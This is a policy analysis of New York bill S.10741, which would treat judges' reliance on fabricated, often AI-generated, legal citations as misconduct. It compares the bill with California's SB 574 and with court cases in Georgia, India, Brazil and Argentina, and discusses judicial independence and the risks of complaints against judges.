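The law's only sentence about judges requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to "publicly revisit" Standard 10.80 and revise it as necessary. It sets no deadline, and the council could comply by holding a public review and changing very little. California arbitrators therefore have a statutory duty not to let AI decide any part of a case, while judges have a standard that the council must review.

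The June 22, 2026, version would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone else who researched or drafted a ruling, had relied on generative AI. According to Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026), Umberg told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that he wanted to "become transparent" about AI in the courts, and the committee approved the bill 7–0. But by then he had agreed to drop the disclosure duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes the replacement as a review of Standard 10.80 every two years. The enacted text omits both the disclosure duty and the two-year interval.

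The Judicial Council's Standard 10.80 asks judges only to consider disclosure, so the deleted duty would have been a real change, although the Daily Journal reported that the council had already adopted similar rules. The duty would also have mattered soon, given that the committee's analysis describes a Los Angeles pilot of Learned Hand's AI clerk for judges and counts active pilots in at least nine other states.

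Legislators weakened the duty on lawyers in a smaller way. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The final law requires only that they verify it. A lawyer who finds a case in a database but never opens it can now argue that this counts as verification, although the separate duty to verify AI output should still cover a false description of the case.

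Even the June version would have differed from S.10741, because a judge's compliance would have depended on disclosing chatbot use, not on whether the cited cases were real. Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice is even less like S.10741. It requires a human official to make decisions on matters such as detention, sentencing and parole, but does not address false citations or create a disciplinary offense.

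### Reversal on appeal

In the murder case *Payne v. State*, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that prosecutor Deborah Leslie had drafted. She eventually acknowledged using AI to draft it, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The Georgia Supreme Court suspended her for six months from practicing before it, Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports. The court also threw out the order, and Hannah Payne's conviction stands while the trial court reconsiders her request for a new trial.

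The judge who signed the order received no penalty. In a passage quoted on the website Spill, the court wrote that its sanctions did not affect any proceedings that the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which disciplines Georgia's judges, might bring. That leaves discipline possible but isn't a referral, and no public case against the judge appears to have followed.

Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a California Court of Appeal panel fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases in a dispute over a dog. The court commissioner who had approved an order containing fake citations has since become a judge. That order brings the number of American rulings known to contain fabricated material to at least seven.

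In both cases the lawyer was punished and the person who signed the order was not. This is partly because an appeals court can correct the ruling and sanction lawyers who appear before it, but normally leaves a judge's conduct to a separate body. It is also easier to blame the person who wrote the false citation than the one who failed to notice it.

An appeals court can also object to how a judge used AI even when the law cited in the ruling is real. In October 2025, a court in Argentina's Chubut province annulled a criminal conviction because the written judgment still contained a chatbot's remark that the text was ready to copy and paste. The court treated this as a sign that the judge had delegated part of the decision to the chatbot. S.10741 would not apply to such a ruling unless it also contained fabricated authority.

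### Two cases abroad that turned to the judge's conduct

India's Supreme Court has gone furthest in treating a false citation as misconduct. In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada rejected objections to a property inspection, citing four decisions that do not exist. According to Indian press reports, she said she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the citations were genuine. The High Court of Andhra Pradesh accepted that she had acted in good faith and upheld her order because she had applied the right law.

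The losing side went to the Supreme Court, which in February 2026 suspended the order and took up the wider problem. It declared that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error in deciding the case. This ruling was interim, and the court had not yet imposed any penalty on the judge.

The declaration answers a question New York's courts have not yet faced: whether an invented precedent is just another legal error. It is broader than Hinchey's bill because it mentions neither knowledge nor recklessness. If the Vijayawada judge's explanation is true, she was negligent at most, and S.10741 would not cover her. Her case might not meet the bill's materiality test either, since the High Court found that the real law supported her order.

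Brazil's case began earlier, in November 2023, when the National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's judges, opened an investigation of a federal judge in Acre. His ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to a national high court. The losing side's lawyer discovered that they did not exist. The judge called it a mistake caused by overwork and said that a member of his staff had drafted the passage. The investigation's result is much less well documented than its opening, so the case is good evidence that a disciplinary body will investigate a false citation, but not of what penalty it would choose.

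The Brazilian council also makes rules for the courts, and in March 2025 it adopted a national AI resolution that requires human review. New York divides these jobs between the Commission and the court administrators. If the Commission learned from a case that a common checking procedure did not work, it would have to persuade the administrators to change the procedure.

### Would New York be the first?

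Hinchey told the Queens Daily Eagle that her bill would be "the first in the country to hold judges accountable" for harm they cause by relying on AI. This is probably true of statutes. California's law imposes no such duty on judges, Virginia's concerns who makes the decision, and the measures in Ohio, Arizona and Arkansas came from courts. Nobody has published a survey of bills in all fifty states, so another legislature may have considered something similar without attracting attention. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk* calls SB 574 "first-in-the-nation", but it is referring to the bill's rules for lawyers and arbitrators, so the two claims don't conflict.

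The claim is too strong if it is about accountability. Every state already has a body that can discipline judges under general conduct rules, and those rules don't exempt mistakes made with AI. However, none of the American rulings whose details are known has led to public discipline of the judge who signed it, and too little has been reported about the Oklahoma case to tell. Complaints are often confidential, so a judge may already have received a private warning.

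The first American judge to face public discipline over an invented case will therefore probably face it under an existing rule. That could happen in Georgia or Oklahoma before the New York Senate votes on Hinchey's bill. The bill will also lapse at the end of December, which gives another state time to pass a similar law first. The foreign cases are consistent with Hinchey's claim to be first, which covered only the United States, but they show that a disciplinary body can act without a statute about AI.

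It would be more accurate to say that New York would have the first state law to name fabricated legal authority in a ruling as judicial misconduct. A legislator who believes that judges cannot currently be disciplined for it would overestimate the bill's effect.

### What each response can do

These responses act at different times and on different people. The table sets out the main strength and limit of each.

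| Response | What it does best | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Changes daily practice quickly, down to which software people may use | Often has no penalty or monitoring |
| Court rule | Binds a whole state's courts and can forbid a task outright | May stop short of judges' own decisions, as in California |
| Statute | Creates duties that court administrators cannot withdraw, including for people outside the courts | Takes a long time, and legislators may bargain away the duty on judges |
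| Discipline | Makes an individual judge answer for the way chambers worked | Leaves the faulty ruling in place |
| Reversal on appeal | Gives the losing party a new decision | Requires someone to notice the error and appeal in time |

If a law clerk is about to paste a chatbot's answer into an eviction order, only a policy, a rule or training is likely to stop the clerk. Once the judge has signed the order, the tenant needs an appeals court or a corrected order, and disciplining the judge two years later will not restore the apartment. But if the same judge signs unchecked orders every week, appeals will correct only the few that tenants challenge. Only a disciplinary investigation can examine the judge's habit, because investigators can question the judge and obtain the drafts.

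S.10741 would create a rule enforced only through judicial discipline. Court administrators could not withdraw the rule, because it would be set by statute, and a judge would have to answer for breaking it. But enforcement would still depend on someone finding the false citation.

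## Would the bill threaten judicial independence?

Judicial independence means judges can decide cases by their own reading of the law and the facts, without fearing punishment from people who dislike the result. It has never protected judges from all discipline, and judges do not need the freedom to cite nonexistent decisions. S.10741 could still affect judicial independence because the legislature would be defining misconduct for another branch of government, and because complaints under the new section would concern the content of rulings, which independence chiefly protects.

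### May the legislature define judicial misconduct?

The constitution covers the Commission's investigations and its power to discipline in two halves of one sentence. Under the first half, the Commission hears complaints "in the manner provided by law", according to the text in Justia's *2006 New York Code* (2006), so the legislature can regulate how the Commission works. The second half lets the Commission discipline a judge "for cause", and refers to a later subdivision on review by the Court of Appeals but not to legislation. It is therefore arguable whether the legislature may also decide what counts as cause.

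Hinchey's side could start from the general rule that a state legislature may pass any law that the state and federal constitutions do not forbid. Nothing in the section forbids a statute on judges' conduct, and the section says its list of causes is incomplete. The legislature already regulates judges' conduct. *Article 2-A. State Commission on Judicial Conduct* defines which judges answer to the Commission, and another part of the Judiciary Law prohibits a judge from hearing a close relative's case. The Commission has disciplined judges who broke that prohibition. A ban on citing fabricated authority could be another duty of this kind.

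The best argument that the bill would threaten judicial independence is that the constitution makes judges subject to "such rules of conduct as may be promulgated" by the chief administrator with the approval of the Court of Appeals, as *Chapter 35 Ethical Judicial Writing* quotes it, and so gives the legislature no role in writing those rules. The legislature has respected this arrangement in the Judiciary Law, which directs the chief administrator to adopt the rules and does not set them out itself. Another worry is that if legislators may declare one thing that judges write to be misconduct, a later legislature might try to declare setting low bail to be misconduct too.

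The legislature has a stronger constitutional basis for regulating some judges than others. The constitution lets it set restrictions on the judges of town, village, district and city courts outside New York City, and the chief administrator's conduct rules for those judges must be consistent with statute. A town justice in Ulster County would therefore have a weaker constitutional objection to S.10741 than a Supreme Court justice in Manhattan, even though the same provisions would apply to both.

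Court of Appeals decisions on slow judges address a similar question. New York statutes give a judge 60 days to decide most civil motions. In *Matter of Greenfield* (1990), the court held that even long delays were normally a matter for court administrators, not for discipline, unless the judge had also defied the administrators or tried to deceive them. The court relaxed that position in *Matter of Gilpatric* (2009), holding that lengthy and inexcusable delays can be misconduct, particularly after administrators have tried to help. In both cases, the legislature had set the duty, but the court decided when a breach was misconduct. Similarly, in *Matter of LaBelle*, a statute imposed the duty to set bail, and the court decided which violations deserved a sanction.

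None of the three settles the matter, because the reported text of S.10741 declares a violation to be misconduct and those statutes did not. A judge charged under the bill could argue that the legislature had taken over a decision that belongs to the Commission and the Court of Appeals.

The court could avoid ruling on that argument for years. If the Commission censured a judge for recklessly citing an invented case, the court might uphold the censure under the existing rule on fidelity to the law, without ruling on the new section. The court could also treat the section as guidance. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission "could" impose sanctions, which suggests that it would keep its discretion, and the Court of Appeals may in any case choose a lighter sanction than the Commission did, or none. The section would then show what the legislature considers serious, and the Commission would still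 decide each case itself. This seems the most likely outcome, though the court makes the final decision on a law that would bind its own members.

Hinchey could make the bill harder to challenge by rewording it as a duty. A rule that a judge *shall not* knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated authority would resemble the prohibition on hearing relatives' cases, and would let the Commission decide when a breach is misconduct. The change would weaken the bill only slightly, because the Commission would almost certainly treat a knowing or reckless breach as misconduct anyway. But it would remove some of the certainty that makes a named offense useful against a judge who claims to have made an ordinary legal error.

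### Who has taken a position

Hinchey is the only named supporter in the press coverage. The Commission has declined to comment while it reviews the text. As of early December 2026, no judges' association, bar association or court official appears to have taken a public position, which is unsurprising because the bill is three weeks old and about to lapse.

Earlier statements about AI do not address the bill. Lebovits argued for the technology in August, before the bill existed, and the court system's advisory committee preferred certification to a ban only in the context of lawyers' filings. If the state bar does take a position, it will be awkward for its president, Taa Grays, who is also vice chair of the Commission that would enforce the law.

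The coverage quotes nobody who has made the practical objections, so they have to be worked out from the bill's reported terms. Concern about the Commission's effect on judicial independence predates the use of chatbots to write briefs. In 2007, the New York County Lawyers' Association's task force on judicial independence set up a subcommittee to recommend changes in the Commission's procedures that would promote independence. At an event at New York University, judges had discussed the Commission as one of the pressures on them, along with the media and court administrators.

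### Complaints about unwelcome rulings

The Commission can now dismiss a complaint that argues only that the judge got the law wrong. Under S.10741, the complainant could instead allege that the judge "fabricated" the law by misdescribing a precedent, and the staff would have to read the precedent before rejecting the complaint.

AI could also multiply such complaints. A group that dislikes a judge could run all the judge's published rulings through an automated citation checker and send the Commission whatever it flags. Suppose a judge has published 200 rulings with 20 citations each, all of them correct. At the 4.1 percent false-alarm rate that Verma measured for one model on court opinions, the checker would flag about 164 citations. Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms, but even a tenth of that number would make a complaint look substantial. Judges who had made unpopular decisions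 would face most of these complaints, whether or not their citations were worse than other judges'.

Several things limit the damage baseless complaints could do. The Commission can dismiss a complaint without telling the judge, so a baseless one need not take up any of the judge's time. A complaint does not remove the judge from the case, so there is one less tactical reason to file it. Lawyers who knowingly make false statements of fact about a judge's conduct risk discipline themselves. The Commission would still need evidence that the judge acted knowingly or recklessly, which a list of flagged citations does not provide.

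The same searches would also find real fabrications, which hardly anyone is looking for now. The Commission could keep that benefit and reduce the burden by sorting complaints when they arrive. An allegation that a case does not exist takes minutes to check and deserves an answer whoever sends it. For an alleged misdescription, the Commission could require the complainant to attach the decision and mark the passage, and could normally wait for any pending appeal. An appeal may take a year or more, and the judge may repeat the mistake in the meantime, but waiting would at least let a court decide what the precedent means before a disciplinary body that includes non-lawyers has to.

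### The complaint against Chief Judge Wilson

Politicians already use the complaint process. Republican lawmakers filed a complaint against Rowan Wilson, the chief judge of the Court of Appeals, over his support for the Second Look Act, a bill that would let people serving sentences of ten years or more ask a judge to reconsider them. At a forum on the bill on February 27, 2026, Wilson called some sentencing laws "stupid", described a judge who had called a defendant an animal, and urged the audience not to vote for such judges, according to Finger Lakes Public Radio's *NY’s top judge faces complaint from GOP lawmakers over sentencing legislation support* (2026).

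Eight Republican legislators complained to the Commission that Wilson had engaged in political activity, which the law forbids for judges. They announced the complaint on March 11 in the New York State Senate's *Assembly and Senate Republican Judiciary Committee Members File Misconduct Complaint* (2026). Assemblymember Michael Tannousis called the remarks a "negative endorsement" of a candidate. A court spokesman replied that a chief judge may comment on legislation that affects the courts and may encourage people to vote in judicial elections.

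Newsday's *Chief judge gets his ethics reviewed* (2026) reports that the Commission closed the case on July 7 without discipline. Wilson had written on March 30 that he should have told voters to inform themselves and express their preferences in elections. The Commission accepted this, noting that he had never named a judge, but added a mild reminder that judges should choose their words carefully. Senator Patricia Canzoneri-Fitzpatrick, one of the complainants, said the Commission should have acknowledged more clearly how serious the remarks were.

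The case offers some reassurance about the Commission, which spent four months on a complaint by prominent politicians and then cleared Wilson. But it also shows how a failed complaint can hurt a judge. Confidentiality binds the Commission but not the person who complains, so the legislators could accuse Wilson at a press conference, while the letter clearing him stayed confidential until Newsday obtained it. A less prominent judge might have to ask for publication to prove that the Commission had dropped the matter.

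Wilson's case concerned a speech, so it is only partial evidence about complaints over rulings. Such complaints could be more damaging, because a legislator could accuse a judge of relying on "fabricated legal authority" in a case that voters already cared about. Most of New York's trial judges have to win elections, and the bill's term would be much easier to use in a campaign than a charge of failing to maintain professional competence.

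### Would judges hide their mistakes?

A judge might learn, a week after dismissing a tenant's claim, that a precedent cited in the ruling does not exist. Issuing a correction that explains the error would help the tenant, but the judge would also be admitting that the ruling contained fabricated authority. The Commission would then have to establish only materiality and the judge's state of mind, so a judge who fears a charge might prefer to say nothing.

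The Post Journal reports that prompt correction is a factor, but this only partly removes that fear. A judge can raise it only after the Commission has opened a case, and would want to know before making a correction that it will not start one.

The new section also may not cover a judge who carelessly includes fabricated authority in a ruling, discovers the truth a week later and keeps quiet. The reported verbs, "includes, relies on or adopts", describe what a judge does when issuing a ruling, so it is unclear whether this judge has "knowingly" included anything. A judge who corrects the error, meanwhile, has to explain how it happened. The Commission could charge the silence under its general powers, but silence is the worse conduct, and the new section should cover it rather than leave it to the older rules.

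Staying silent is still risky for the judge, because the opposing party has a copy of the ruling and may find the fabricated case at any time. The judge would then have to explain both the error and the delay. The Court of Appeals held a refusal to cooperate heavily against the judge in *O'Connor*, and it would probably view concealment similarly.

Judges can be tempted to stay silent about AI errors even without S.10741. Judges Neals and Wingate faced no law like it in 2025, and neither publicly acknowledged that AI was involved until a senator had written to them. Embarrassment was apparently enough to keep them quiet. The bill would give judges another reason for silence, but nobody has measured how much difference that would make.

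A limited protection for judges who report their own errors would address most of this worry. The legislature could bar a charge of recklessness, but not of knowing fabrication, if a judge with no earlier violation tells all the parties about the error within, say, 14 days of discovering it. California's new law gives lawyers a similar grace period. But a reckless judge whose ruling had harmed someone could then escape public discipline by sending a letter. That may be a fair exchange for a first violation, since the harmed party most needs to be told about the error.

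### Would judges stop using AI?

Despite the bill's exclusion for AI use, the safest response for judges might be to use no AI and learn nothing about it. The court system's AI training and the approved chatbot's logs could both become evidence of recklessness. A judge who avoids AI creates no logs and need not take the training.

That response would do little to prevent false citations in general, because most of the known ones in New York come from parties' filings. It would also deprive chambers of software that can flag doubtful citations in a brief. Some deterrence is welcome, because the court system has already advised against asking a general chatbot for precedents and the public would lose nothing if judges stopped doing it.

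Lawyers' experience suggests that the loss would be small. Courts have fined lawyers over AI citations since 2023, but the Queens Daily Eagle reports major adoption of AI by lawyers and law firms over the past year. But judges may respond differently. A law firm makes money by working faster and can absorb a fine of a few thousand dollars, while a judge earns the same salary with or without AI and has a public reputation to lose. The Northwestern survey found that most federal judges used AI rarely or never, so many could easily give it up.

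Judges could also protect themselves by citing less. If a trial judge denies a motion in one line and cites no authority, the ruling contains nothing that anyone could call fabricated. The losing party would then know less about why it lost, and an appeals court would have less to review. Judges already have good reasons to write short orders, above all their caseloads, so it would be hard to tell whether the bill was making rulings shorter. The recklessness requirement should limit this effect, since a judge who has looked up the cases has little to fear from citing them. If the legislature later lowered the standard to carelessness, judges would be more tempted to leave out their reasons.

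### Political pressure through referral

A referral to the Assembly would involve elected politicians in a process that the constitution mostly keeps them out of. Under the rules in Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022), the legislature's leaders choose too few of the Commission's members for those appointees to discipline a judge on their own.

Impeachment is different because a majority of the Assembly is enough to begin it. If the Commission reprimanded a judge over a ruling that angered legislators, they could demand that it also refer the finding. Because of the bill, the Commission would then have to choose between refusing, which would look like protecting a colleague, and referring the finding, which would look like recommending impeachment.

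New York has seen this kind of pressure before. In 1996 Lorin Duckman, a criminal court judge in Brooklyn, lowered the bail of a man accused of abusing his former girlfriend, and the man killed her after his release. Governor George Pataki called for Duckman's removal and threatened to take the matter to the State Senate if the Commission did not act. The Commission investigated and charged Duckman over his conduct in other cases, and a divided Court of Appeals removed him in 1998. Even if that conduct justified his removal, other judges could see that the investigation had begun with a bail decision and a governor's threat.

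On the other hand, Pataki did not need a referral to make his threat, and today's legislators do not need one either.

The referral provision is the part of the bill least vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The Assembly has the power to impeach, and an instruction to forward a finding looks like procedure, which the constitution leaves to the legislature. Since a court would be unlikely to strike the provision down, removing it is up to Hinchey when she rewrites the bill for 2027, and she would lose very little by doing so.
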